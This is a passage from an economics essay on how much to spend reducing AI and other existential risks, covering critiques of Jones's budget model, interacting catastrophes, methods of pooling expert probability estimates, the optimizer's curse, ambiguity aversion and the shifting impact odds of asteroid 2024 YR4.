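### Safety and the pace of AI

Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* questions whether safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development. Jones takes the arrival of AI as given and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. Lashkari points out that most of the safety measures experts have proposed would also affect development. If a law required six months of testing before a release, most of the cost would come from the six-month delay rather than the testers' salaries.

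The sums involved make the separation harder. Lashkari put all AI investment at about 1 percent of American GDP, so a safety budget of 15.8 percent of GDP would be about 16 times that investment. He put American spending on climate change, a danger with more predictable trends, at 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP.

Jones's slides list slowing down as one possible way to reduce the risk, along with safety research and concentrating on narrow uses such as medicine. If slowing down counts as prevention, the model still applies, but "spending" has to include the benefits people give up, which could be large. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) considers how far to use a technology that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. If AI raised growth to 10 percent a year, people whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their consumption would accept a one-time extinction risk of 33 percent. More cautious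 people would accept 2 percent or less, or about 25 percent if AI also halved death rates.

The last result matters most for judging the harm from delay. About 3 million Americans die each year. If AI would halve that number, a year's delay would lead to 1.5 million more deaths, which equals the expected American deaths from a 0.44 percent chance of extinction. A year's pause would then have to cut the risk by more than 0.44 percentage points to be worthwhile. People who doubt that AI will cure anything would accept a pause for a much smaller reduction in risk.

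Some prevention, such as network security, can still be budgeted separately, so Lashkari's objection is much stronger against budgets of several percent of GDP than against the first few billion dollars.

### Benefits that cross borders

A country that prevents an AI catastrophe protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing. Chevalier argued that this makes both of Jones's benchmarks doubtful, because car safety and Covid precautions mostly benefit the people who adopt them. Someone who stayed home in 2020 lowered her own risk most of all, and a government that bought vaccines could give them to its own citizens first.

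The spillover alone does not lower the American budget in Jones's model, because he counted only American lives, and Americans get the same protection whether or not other countries share it. But countries may spend too little if each hopes that another will pay. Suppose a programme would save two countries $10 billion each in expected losses. If it costs $12 billion, neither will buy it alone, even though it would save them $20 billion together. If it costs $6 billion, either would gain by buying it, but each would gain more if the other bought it.

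A country that acts alone also spends too little for the world as a whole. About one person in 24 lives in the United States, so with logarithmic returns, a planner who valued all lives equally would spend about 24 times as much as one who counted only Americans. The factor would be smaller in practice because official values of life are roughly proportional to income.

Chevalier worried more about restricting AI development than about funding safety research. If rich countries fund the research, others can use the results without paying, which is unfair but does not increase the danger. If rich countries restrict development, others may speed up to gain the business, and the risk could rise. Lower-income countries would be most tempted by the immediate gains. She saw some encouragement in planetary defence, where American scientists are taking part in Europe's Hera mission. But she called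 efforts to cooperate on AI new and controversial, and the low price per life implied by asteroid spending made her doubt that governments would approach Jones's figures.

AI developers face the same problem on a smaller scale. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones described their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, where each party's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off (Gilson, 2026). A developer that slows down gives up its lead while the others carry on, so each keeps racing and hopes to be the safest in the race. Jones suggested taxing the specialised chips used for AI and spending the money on safety research. Such a tax would make every developer contribute and make racing a little more expensive. He compared international control of AI to the control of nuclear weapons, but thought it could be harder if billions of people have access to the technology.

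### Cheaper lives elsewhere

A third group objects to spending $10 million to save one life. Impatient_Longtermist (2025) summarised Jones's paper in a forum post, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), and calculated that the United States should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much on AI safety as the whole world did in 2024. A commenter replied that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each. At that price, $10 million saves 2,000 people, so anyone who cares equally about all lives should not pay $10 million to save one.

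The objection is sound against Jones's percentages but much weaker against a modest increase. With the superforecasters' 2.13 percent risk and a death toll of 820 million, the same extra $1 billion on top of $2 billion over ten years would save lives at about $1,000 each if a doubling of spending removes 10 percent of the risk, and about $10,000 each if a doubling removes only 1 percent. GiveWell's cost of $5,000 per life is between the two, so a donor who values all lives equally could reasonably choose either cause. The comparison would shift towards global health as AI safety budgets grew, and back towards AI safety if donors used up the $5,000 opportunities.

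The post's author replied that Jones was addressing policymakers, and had therefore used the standard American value of a life and counted only American lives. If Americans died in proportion to their share of the world's population, the same $1 billion would save American lives at $24,000 to $240,000 each, far below the $10 million that agencies already pay. Global health charities save hardly any American lives, so they are not a competing option for a policymaker who counts only those lives. She should pay at most $10 million per life, and should not pay that much while cheaper ways of saving Americans remain.

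Another commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* worried more about scale than price. People in the field already accuse one another of having made the danger worse, and the commenter feared that a government spending $100 billion a year would do net harm. Jones's slides describe $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of GDP, as easy to justify. Over ten years it would cost about $3,000 per American. At $10 million per life, that pays for itself if it lowers the risk by 0.03 percentage points, or 3 percent of a 1 percent risk. That is a small reduction, but the spending would not be justified if it raised the risk, as the commenter feared.

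### Effort that no budget records

Jones argued that because the United States "spent" about 4 percent of GDP on Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent, spending a similar sum on AI risk would be reasonable. Almost all of that 4 percent was lost activity, such as restaurant meals and travel, rather than money budgeted for pandemic prevention, and people gave up much of it without being ordered to. Jones cautions that the loss was probably not the right amount, and the pandemic was short compared with the decade of spending he has in mind.

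The benchmark therefore measures a sacrifice, whereas the figures for AI safety measure grants and salaries. Comparing the two understates how much people are doing about AI, because developers also give things up. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their model training for safety reasons. This delayed research and products, and no AI safety budget includes those delays.

A hypothetical company that spends $10 billion a year on computing for training would waste about $385 million by leaving it idle for two weeks. That is more than Lee's estimate of annual global spending on AI safety. The cost would be lower if the company used the machines for something else, and higher if it lost customers to a competitor.

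Counting restraint as spending would narrow the gap between AI and asteroids but not close it. Even using the low estimate of AI risk and the asteroid risk before the surveys, closing the gap would take about $40 billion a year. By Lee's figures for capabilities spending, the whole industry would have to stop capabilities work for three to ten weeks every year to give up that much. Using today's smaller asteroid risk, the stoppage would have to be far longer.

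Nobody gives up revenue to avoid an asteroid impact, so NASA's budget is a fair measure of the American effort on asteroid defence. A low budget for AI risk could mean that a country neglects the risk, or that it relies on rules that slow developers down. To compare spending on the two risks, a planner would need to know what the rules cost and how much risk they removed. A pause may be worth far more than the lost output if developers use it to fix a dangerous fault, but it may be worth nothing if it lets a less careful competitor take the lead.

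## Does the right budget for one risk depend on the other risks?

The allocation formula came from adding the risks together. That works for ordinary dangers, since preventing a car crash saves lives whatever happens with pneumonia. It is slightly wrong for dangers that could each end humanity, because humanity can go extinct only once. Surviving the century means surviving all of these risks, and if they are independent, the chance of that is the product of the chances of surviving each one.

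Removing a risk is worth more when the other risks are small. Suppose one catastrophe has a 20 percent chance of happening and another has a 10 percent chance. The chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent. Eliminating the second risk would raise it to 80 percent, a gain of 8 points instead of 10, because a fifth of the time the first catastrophe kills everyone anyway. If the first risk were only 1 percent, eliminating the second would gain 9.9 points.

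Multiplying also shifts money towards the larger risks. Cutting the 20 percent risk by one point raises the chance of surviving both to 72.9 percent, while cutting the 10 percent risk by one point raises it only to 72.8 percent. With a product in place of the sum, the allocation formula becomes

x = e × r ÷ (1 − r) ÷ μ

where x is spending, e is elasticity, r is the remaining probability of the catastrophe, and μ is the same for every risk. The only new part is 1 − r, which turns the probability into odds. If elasticities are equal, a 50 percent risk should get 99 times as much money as a 1 percent risk, instead of 50 times. A 2 percent risk should get 2.02 times as much as a 1 percent risk, so at that level the change hardly matters.

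### An experiment on dividing the money

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested whether people understand this. They illustrate the problem with two catastrophes, which humanity has a 4 percent and a 40 percent chance of surviving. Raising the first chance from 4 to 9 percent makes the chance of surviving both 3.6 percent. Raising the second from 40 to 80 percent makes it only 3.2 percent, although that is eight times as large an increase in percentage points. The first change helps more because it more than doubles one of the survival chances, while the second change exactly doubles the other.

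In their model, each dollar spent on a risk raises the chance of surviving it by a constant amount. The best way to divide the budget then depends on one ratio for each risk, which is the current chance of surviving it divided by the increase in that chance if the whole budget were spent on it. Here is an invented example with a budget of $100 million.

| Risk | Chance of surviving it now | Gain from the whole budget | Ratio | Best allocation |
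|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 percent | 40 points | 0.5 | $75 million |
| B | 30 percent | 30 points | 1.0 | $25 million |
| C | 60 percent | 20 points | 3.0 | $0 |

Every $100 million spent on a risk raises its ratio by 1. The planner spends the first $50 million on A, which brings its ratio up to B's, and then splits the other $50 million evenly between A and B. C gets nothing. This is the water-filling pattern again. The best division raises the chance of surviving all three risks from 3.6 percent to 11.3 percent. An even three-way split raises it to 8.9 percent, and giving everything to A, where a dollar buys the most percentage points, raises it to 10.8 percent.

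The researchers recruited American adults online. Each participant imagined running an organisation that fights existential risks and, in six problems drawn from a set of 120, divided a hypothetical $100 million among three such risks. The researchers analysed the answers of 2,072 people who passed an attention check, 783 in the first experiment and 1,289 in the second.

The participants spread the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured evenness with entropy, which is 0 if one risk gets everything and about 1.10 if all three get the same. The best allocations averaged 0.83, about the same as a 68/21/11 split, while participants averaged 1.03, about the same as a 50/30/20 split. Some of this difference may come from averaging participants' allocations within each task. If half the participants put everything on one risk and half put everything on another, their average is an even split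 between the two, which nobody chose.

The other finding, which doesn't depend on evenness, is that participants paid too little attention to how likely humanity was to survive each risk. They did give more money to risks that responded well to it, as they should. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple rule to the best allocations and to the participants' allocations. The chance of survival had a weight of 3.63 in the best allocations and 0.97 in the participants'. The weights for responsiveness were much closer, at 2.98 and 2.39.

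In the second experiment, the researchers described how money would raise the chance of avoiding each disaster. They also told one group the factor by which the whole budget would multiply that chance, which is nearly the answer. The allocations did not improve, and 59 percent of that group failed the attention check, compared with about a third of the others.

Elga and colleagues think people rely on rules of thumb that work better when risks add than when they multiply. But if risks added and returns were constant, the best choice would be to give all the money to the risk that spending reduces most, and participants didn't do that either. Spreading money makes more sense when returns diminish, as they usually do outside a laboratory. Participants may have spread their money out of habit, even though the instructions ruled out diminishing returns. The researchers acknowledge that constant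 returns are unrealistic and that they tested members of the public, not policymakers.

A second experiment used risks closer to the ones forecasters discuss. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants played 100 rounds, each with a 2.5, 5 or 10 percent chance of losing all their earnings and any chance to earn more. Each £0.02 they paid halved the risk in that round, so the best payment rises by roughly £0.02 each time the risk doubles. Participants paid too much against small risks and too little against larger ones, so they lost everything more often than they would have with the best strategy.

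If officials make the same mistake, they will underfund the largest dangers. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with how much it would reduce the total risk, so that they don't have to do the multiplication in their heads.

### How much it matters at realistic levels

The survival chances in the experiment ranged from 1 to 99 percent. A commenter in a forum discussion of the paper pointed out that humanity had less than a 0.1 percent chance of surviving all three disasters in the paper's illustrated task. The commenter thought the real risks were at most 10 percent each, and that adding up risks that small would be close enough.

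Elga largely agreed. If humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving one risk and a 99 percent chance of surviving another, a small cut in the first risk is worth 10 percent more than an equal cut in the second. If the chance of surviving the first is 80 percent, the cut is worth about 24 percent more. In general, the ratio between the two values is the larger survival chance divided by the smaller. Elga credited Toby Ord, who had noted in Appendix D of *The Precipice* (2020) that the effect nearly vanishes when all the risks are small.

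For AI and asteroids, the rule gives a correction in AI's favour of about 2 percent on the superforecasters' estimate of AI risk by 2100 and about 14 percent on the AI specialists'. Even someone who thinks AI has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone should value cutting that risk by one percentage point only ten times as much as cutting the asteroid risk by one point. The gap in risk per dollar is much larger. It is about 120 times on the low estimate of AI risk and today's asteroid risk, even if each year of asteroid work protects people for 50 years. The correction is even smaller for catastrophes that leave survivors. If two disasters would each kill a tenth of humanity, the second still kills almost as many people after the first as it would have alone.

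### Risks that come together

The product rule assumes that the risks are independent. Ord's book also proposes a Principle of Proportionality for cases where risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which is more tractable. *A Critique of The Precipice* quotes this principle, which is to fund each risk "in proportion to its contribution to total risk". A risk's contribution can differ from its probability if the same conditions cause several catastrophes.

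| How the risks are related | Total risk | Points saved by eliminating A | Points saved by eliminating B |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never happen together | 11.0 percent | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| They are independent | 10.9 percent | 9.9 | 0.9 |
| B happens only where A also does | 10.0 percent | 9.0 | 0 |

In the last case, eliminating the smaller risk saves nobody, because everyone it would have killed would die from A anyway. This could apply to two dangers that both arise when governments fail to cooperate, such as an AI race and an engineered pandemic. It does not apply to asteroids, because politics does not affect their orbits.

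The critics object that Ord gave no justification for the principle beyond crediting Cotton-Barratt, and that it was only a conjecture in what they took to be the original source. But Ord suggested in an endnote that changing the odds of any event by a given factor might take about the same resources. If so, the principle follows for independent risks. Cutting the odds of a 20 percent risk by 1 percent raises the chance of survival by 0.2 percent, and doing the same to a 1 percent risk raises it by 0.01 percent. The larger risk should therefore get 20 times as much money, in proportion to the remaining probabilities. The endnote doesn't establish whether Ord's assumption about resources is true of AI or asteroids.

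### Projects that pass alone but fail together

Averting one catastrophe can also change how much it is worth paying to avert another. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) studied disasters that reduce a society's consumption without ending the society. They showed that even if each of several such disasters is worth averting when considered alone, a society may do best to avert only some of them.

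In their simplest example, consumption is 1 today and would be 1 in the future without catastrophes. Two catastrophes are certain to strike in between unless averted, and each halves future consumption. Averting either one costs 35 percent of consumption, both today and in the future. Welfare in each period is −1 divided by consumption, so losing a dollar hurts more when people are poorer. People would give up to 40 percent of consumption to avert either catastrophe, so averting either one passes a cost-benefit test.

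| Choice | Consumption today | Future consumption | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Averting one of the two catastrophes is best, though averting both is better than averting neither. People would pay up to 40 percent of consumption to avert either one while the other is still coming, because that other catastrophe would leave them poor and make any further loss hurt more. Once they have averted one, they would pay only 33 percent to avert the second, which is less than it costs.

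Martin and Pindyck summarise their general result as "benefits add but costs multiply". If the first project has a benefit of B, measured in welfare instead of dollars, the second is worth doing only if its benefits are more than 1 + B times its costs. Choosing projects one at a time can therefore lead to the wrong set of projects. In one example with three catastrophes, averting the first costs a third of consumption and is worth half of consumption. Averting either of the others costs a fifth and is worth three-eighths. Averting the first is the best single project, but the best plan is to avert only the other two.

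Small projects can cause the same problem if there are enough of them. Suppose a country faces many small catastrophes, and averting each one is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent. With the same attitude to losses as in the first example, the country should avert only 17 of them.

Martin and Pindyck also applied their model to seven real risks, using numbers they called rough. Assuming the same aversion to losses as before, they found that society should avert a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With a stronger aversion, they found that society should also avert a climate catastrophe, but no longer bioterrorism or storms. The usual test, which judges each project on its own, works in their model only if welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption.

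The seven risks did not include AI or asteroids, but the model can give a rough idea of the effect. Martin and Pindyck's method treats the death of a tenth of the population as roughly equivalent to losing half of consumption. On that basis, eliminating all AI risk would raise the hurdle for asteroid defence from 1 to between 1.01 and 1.15, depending on the estimate of AI risk and the aversion to losses. Finding the last large asteroids would clear that hurdle even at a cost of $1.5 million per life saved, since agencies pay about $10 million.

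The effect matters more for programmes as big as the one Jones recommended for AI, which would take about a sixth of American consumption. Three such programmes, for AI, pandemics and nuclear war, would together take 40 percent. Jones calculated the AI budget as though it were the only one, and Martin and Pindyck's main criticism of climate economics is that it treats the climate budget the same way.

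### One programme, several risks

A programme can also reduce more than one risk. Martin and Pindyck put the annual chances of nuclear and biological terrorist attacks at 4 percent each. Suppose better intelligence would prevent 30 percent of nuclear attacks and 10 percent of biological ones. It would then prevent an average of 0.016 attacks a year, and an analyst who counted only the nuclear attacks would miss a quarter of that total.

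The difference is larger for measures that help people survive whatever the cause. *A Critique of The Precipice* argues for strengthening the systems that supply food, water, medicine and shelter, partly because they would also help in disasters that nobody has foreseen. Suppose a programme to grow food without sunlight costs $200 million a year and saves an expected 5 lives from asteroid impacts, 15 from volcanic eruptions and 60 from nuclear war. As asteroid defence alone, it costs $40 million per life, and an agency should reject it. Across all three risks, it costs $2.5 million per life and is a good buy. If a government sets budgets risk by risk, under either the proportional or the equal-marginal rule, each agency may leave such a programme to the others.

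### Reducing one risk by raising another

Some measures reduce one danger and increase another. Research on pathogens prepares doctors for natural outbreaks but could also help cause an engineered one. Similarly, Sagan and Ostro worried that a country could use asteroid deflection technology as a weapon.

A small chance of misuse would cancel the benefit of an asteroid deflection system. If the remaining asteroid risk is an average of 100 deaths a year, a system that halved it would save 50 lives a year. The risk of an attack with an asteroid big enough to kill 2 billion people would outweigh that benefit if the probability of an attack were more than 1 in 40 million a year. Nobody could show that the chance of misuse was so low. However, the threat exists only if the system can move an asteroid that large, which current technology may not be able to do.

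A system limited to asteroids that can destroy a city is easier to justify. On the earlier assumption of 50 deaths a year from local impacts, halving that risk would save 25 lives a year. Misuse that killed a million people would cancel this benefit only if its annual chance were at least 1 in 40,000, and a country that wants to destroy a city has easier ways to do it. The danger of misuse is therefore a reason to limit or postpone powerful deflection systems.

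AI has more links to other risks than asteroids do. It could help someone design a pathogen, so a safeguard against that would reduce both AI risk and pandemic risk. Forecasters might count a pandemic caused by such a pathogen as an AI risk, a pandemic risk, or both, so a planner who adds the two estimates could count the same deaths twice.

AI might also reduce other risks. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives this as one reason to work on AI safety, but it adds little to the case if the other risks are small. Suppose transformative AI is certain to arrive and all other extinction risks add up to 5 percent. Raising the chance that AI is safe by one percentage point then raises humanity's chance of survival by 0.95 points. If safe AI eliminated every other risk, the same increase would raise it by a full point, about 5 percent more.

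The link matters more for money spent on the other risks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the 2022 forecasting tournament to estimate future pandemic risk. Some forecasters might assign a low chance to an engineered pandemic by 2100 and a high chance to explosive economic growth. The paper takes this to mean that they expect transformative AI to arrive first. On that reading, their pandemic estimate is low partly because of AI, so a planner who expects AI later than they do should use a higher one.

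The value of asteroid work depends on AI in a similar way, because much of it comes from protection that lasts for decades. Suppose there is a 50% chance that within ten years AI will either kill everyone or make asteroids trivial to find and deflect. The orbits that astronomers measure this year would then be useful for ten years if that happens and 50 if it doesn't, or 30 on average. AI's risk per dollar spent is 5,900 times that of asteroids, or about 120 times after counting 50 years of protection. Counting 30 years instead makes it about 200 times.

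## What if the estimates of probability and harm are unreliable?

Astronomers estimate how often asteroids hit Earth by counting craters and surveying the objects that come near, and their estimates of today's risk agree to within about a factor of two. The AI estimates come from people's judgement, and under a proportional budget, disagreements between them can lead to large differences in spending. Suppose planetary defence gets $100 million a year for today's risk of about 100 deaths a year. At the same rate, AI would get $224 billion a year using the superforecasters' median estimate, $1.3 trillion using the AI specialists' median, and $1.2 billion using the estimate of a sceptic who thinks an AI catastrophe is as unlikely as a civilisation-ending asteroid impact.

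A wrong estimate distorts the budget more than it raises the total remaining risk. Suppose a planner has a budget of 100 to divide between two equally large risks with the logarithmic returns of the earlier table. If she overestimates one of them fivefold, she gives it 83 instead of 50, and the total remaining risk is about 5 percent higher than with an equal split. If she overestimates it a hundredfold, the total is about 27 percent higher.

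Even a calculated probability can mislead, because the calculation may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* that an expert's calculated risk is the probability of the event if the argument has no flaw. If a flaw is much more likely than the calculated event, the figure is suspect. For example, AI Impacts assumed that an extinction-level asteroid impact has a 1 in 100 million chance of happening each year. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this figure is badly wrong and the true one is 1 in 100,000 a year, that possibility alone doubles the risk. Lee used the same reasoning against very low estimates of AI risk.

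### Averaging the experts

A planner who wants to minimise expected loss should use the mean probability. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1 percent and another at 10 percent, and she thinks they are equally likely to be right. If the disaster would kill a billion people, the expected loss is 1 million deaths if the first expert is right and 100 million if the second is. The average is 50.5 million, the same figure she gets by using the mean probability of 5.05 percent.

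The geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers' product, is only 1 percent. If the elasticities are equal, a planner who used it would give the risk about a fifth as much money relative to the other risks.

Many forecasting researchers nevertheless prefer a version of the geometric mean called logarithmic pooling. They convert each probability to odds, take the geometric mean of the odds and convert the result back to a probability. For 0.1 and 10 percent, this gives 1.04 percent. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates the method's advantage with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, another looks under the second, and neither sees it. Each then puts almost 50 percent on the third bed, so the mean of their forecasts is also almost 50 percent. But someone who knew what both had seen would be nearly certain it was under the third,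 and logarithmic pooling gives about 95 percent.

Logarithmic pooling also does well in practice. When Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared ways of combining about 1,300 people's forecasts on 69 geopolitical questions, it was more accurate than the simple mean.

Averaged estimates of very small risks may be too high because there is more room to overstate a small risk than to understate it. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, a 2014 paper, explains that random error pushes the average probability towards 50 percent, because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 100 percent. If the true risk is 0.1 percent, an expert can overstate it by ten percentage points but can understate it by at most a tenth of a point. If nine experts say 0.1 percent and a tenth expert mistakenly says 10 percent, the mean is 1.09 percent, about eleven times the true risk, while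 the median is still 0.1 percent.

The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues the opposite for someone who doesn't know which expert to trust. If one expert says 1 percent and another says 10 percent, logarithmic pooling gives about 3.2 percent and the mean gives 5.5 percent, which the essay considers better. The difference grows when one expert is extremely confident. If one engineer puts the chance that a dam will fail this year at 10 percent and another puts it at 1 in a billion, logarithmic pooling gives about 1 in 95,000, and a town that relied on that estimate might do nothing. If the second engineer says zero, the pooled estimate is also zero, whatever the first one says.

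The right method for combining estimates therefore depends on why the experts disagree. Logarithmic pooling is suitable when they have seen different evidence, and the mean when they hold rival theories, only one of which can be right. The dispute over AI looks more like a clash of theories, since most of the evidence is public and people disagree about what it implies for systems that don't exist yet. That is a reason to use the mean, unless the highest estimates are mistakes.

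Past forecasting contests can't settle which forecasting method to use for rare disasters. They commonly use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). If the true chance of an event is 1 percent, a forecaster who always says 5 percent scores only 0.0016 worse on average than one who always says 1 percent, which is tiny compared with the usual differences between methods. But if spending is proportional to estimated risk, her forecast would lead to a budget five times as large.

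Most published figures for AI risk are medians, which can be far below the mean. If five experts estimate the risk at 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 40 percent, the median is 1 percent, logarithmic pooling gives 0.8 percent and the mean is 9.2 percent. A planner who minimises expected loss and trusts the five equally should use 9.2 percent, though 8 percentage points of that come from the expert who said 40 percent.

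The mean should also fall as time passes without a disaster. If the estimates of 0.1 and 10 percent are annual chances, ten years without a disaster make the higher one less believable, and the mean falls from 5.05 to about 2.7 percent. After 50 such years it is about 0.15 percent. This reasoning works for dangers that are present every year, like a weak dam. It is much less useful for AI, because people who expect a catastrophe expect it from future systems.

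### The case for discounting speculative estimates

When people estimate the value of many options and choose the highest, they tend to choose one whose value they have overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option can fall substantially short of its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. The problem is worst when some estimates are much less certain than others, because the least certain ones are the most likely to be much too high.

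In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated choosing among 30 invented charity programmes using unreliable estimates. The programmes' true effects varied around zero with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 100 lives per million dollars. Half were well-studied programmes whose estimates had errors with a standard deviation of 50, and half were speculative ones with errors of 200. The programme with the highest estimate was speculative 93 percent of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Choosing the well-studied programme with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives.

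Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards a starting guess. If the starting guess is zero, the planner multiplies the estimate by

1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

The correction factor is 0.8 for well-studied programmes and 0.2 for speculative ones, so a speculative programme has to look four times as good to rank equally. With the correction, the simulated planner picked the better kind of programme 75 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent without it.

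People who look for the most neglected catastrophe are also choosing the highest estimate from a long list, so the comparison between AI and asteroids needs a correction too. Suppose a planner first guesses that the two have equal risk per dollar, then applies the formula to the logarithm of the ratio. If errors in such ratios are as widely spread as true differences, the multiple of 5,900 shrinks to 77. If the errors are twice as widely spread, it shrinks to about 6. The smaller multiple of 200, which uses the asteroid risk before the surveys, shrinks to 14 or 3. These are medians, and the means would be higher, but a difference in elasticity could reverse a multiple of 3 or 6.

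The discount depends on the ratio between the spread of errors in the estimates and the spread of true values, and nobody knows either. If both spreads grow in proportion, a more uncertain estimate needs no extra discount. The true sizes of catastrophic risks differ by factors of thousands, which suggests a smaller discount. titotal notes that the optimizer's curse is weaker when the same errors affect several estimates, and that a correction based on guesses can introduce new errors. GiveWell makes no general adjustment for the curse, but it multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence comes largely from one experiment.

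Forecasters' records are another reason for doubt. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checks the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. Individual superforecasters and experts did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. If they can't do better than these rules over three years, their estimates for 2100 deserve little confidence.

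Planners can't tell from these records which way to adjust the estimates, though. Participants who were more accurate in the short run were neither more nor less worried about existential risk. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. Both groups had expected slower progress in AI, but they were too optimistic about climate technology. The AI results give no support for cutting their estimates of AI risk towards zero. They also don't show that the estimates are too low, since faster progress doesn't necessarily mean greater danger.

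### The case for giving bad possibilities more weight

Most people would rather bet on a jar with 50 red balls and 50 black ones than on a jar with an unknown mixture of the two, whichever colour they have to bet on. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni apply it to climate policy in *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*. They object that a planner who averages the experts' estimates acts as she would if every expert agreed on the average, so their disagreement doesn't affect her decision. They think it can be rational to care about the disagreement itself, particularly when there is no scientific way to tell which expert is right.

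Suppose two experts put a risk at 2 and 10 percent, and a government can afford one of two measures. One would lower the estimates to 1 and 9 percent, the other to 2 and 8. Each cuts the average from 6 to 5, but an ambiguity-averse planner prefers the second because it lowers the higher estimate more. Berger and colleagues found that this effect was the main reason for stronger climate policy in their model. Experts disagree more about the risk at higher temperatures, so cutting emissions narrows the disagreement as well as lowering the average risk.

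As an alternative to Jones's method, Lashkari raised the more extreme rule of choosing the budget that does best under the worst plausible probability. The table shows how much the choice of method matters for the estimates of 0.1 and 10 percent.

| Method | The planner acts as if the risk were |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic pooling | 1.04 percent |
| Mean | 5.05 percent |
| Mean of the squares, then the square root (mild ambiguity aversion) | 7.07 percent |
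| Highest estimate | 10 percent |

Under the worst-case rule, the most alarmed expert sets the budget, which is the opposite defect to logarithmic pooling. The rule also applies to every risk at once, so the asteroid budget would have to follow the most alarming view of comets.

Ambiguity aversion can also reduce spending if people are unsure what the money will do. TranSpread's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025) describes a climate policy model by Peixin Liu and colleagues. In the model, aversion to ambiguity about climate damage raised spending on cutting emissions, but aversion to ambiguity about the cost of the cuts lowered it. For AI, both the danger and the effect of spending are ambiguous. If the worst plausible case is that safety spending speeds up AI, a planner who prepares for the worst would not fund the projects that might have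 that effect.

Ambiguity aversion may have only a modest effect on how much should be spent. Treich (2010), in *The value of a statistical life under ambiguity aversion*, showed that it raises the value of a statistical life under plausible conditions. But his numerical example suggested that it cannot justify the large extra sums that environmental agencies seem to spend on poorly understood risks.

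A planner could use both adjustments, since discounting corrects an estimate that is probably too high and ambiguity aversion reflects her attitude to the remaining uncertainty. She should discount first, because otherwise she would spend extra to avoid a danger that is partly an estimation error.

### An estimate that moved every day

In early 2025 astronomers thought asteroid 2024 YR4 might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The table uses figures from Sky at Night Magazine, except for the last, which comes from the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025). The right-hand column shows how a $100 million budget set on 29 January would have changed if it had been kept in proportion to the estimated probability of impact.

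| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact | Proportional budget |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 1.2 percent | $100 million |
| 7 February | 2.3 percent | $192 million |
| 18 February | 3.1 percent | $258 million |
| 19 February | 1.5 percent | $125 million |
| 20 February | 0.28 percent | $23 million |
| 23 February | 0.005 percent | $420,000 |
| 24 February | 0.004 percent | $330,000 |

NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the asteroid's estimated chance of hitting Earth peaked at 3.1 percent, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. Spending could not have followed this estimate from day to day, because no agency could hire engineers on 18 February and dismiss them two days later.

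The estimated chance of an asteroid impact can rise and then fall without anyone making a mistake. A new asteroid's orbit is uncertain, so astronomers work out a range of places where it might be on the day of closest approach. As ESA (2025) explained, Earth fills a larger fraction of that range as the range shrinks. If Earth covers a hundredth of the range, the chance of impact is about 1 percent. If better observations shrink the range to a third of its size and Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3 percent. Further observations usually then show that Earth is outside the range, and the chance drops to almost nothing. A 3 percent estimate should end this way 97 times out of 100.

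A planner who knows that the estimate will soon improve should usually pay for the observations first. If a deflection mission costs $1 billion and a few weeks of extra telescope time cost $1 million, observing first costs $32 million on average, because there is only a 3.1 percent chance that the mission will be needed. With nearly eight years until the possible impact, a few weeks' delay would do little harm. The steady part of an asteroid budget can follow the long-run frequency of impacts, with a reserve for an object that remains threatening after more observations.

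Better estimates are worth paying for only if they might change a decision. Suppose AI has either a 0.1 or a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, each equally likely, and a $100 billion programme would remove 1 percent of the risk. Counting American lives at $10 million each, the programme is worth $34 billion if the lower figure is right and $3.4 trillion if the higher one is. A government that must decide now should fund it. But if research could reveal the right figure first, the government would have a 50 percent chance of saving a net $66 billion by dropping the programme, so the research is worth up to $33 billion. If the programme cost $10 billion, it would be worth funding on either figure, and the research would be worth nothing.

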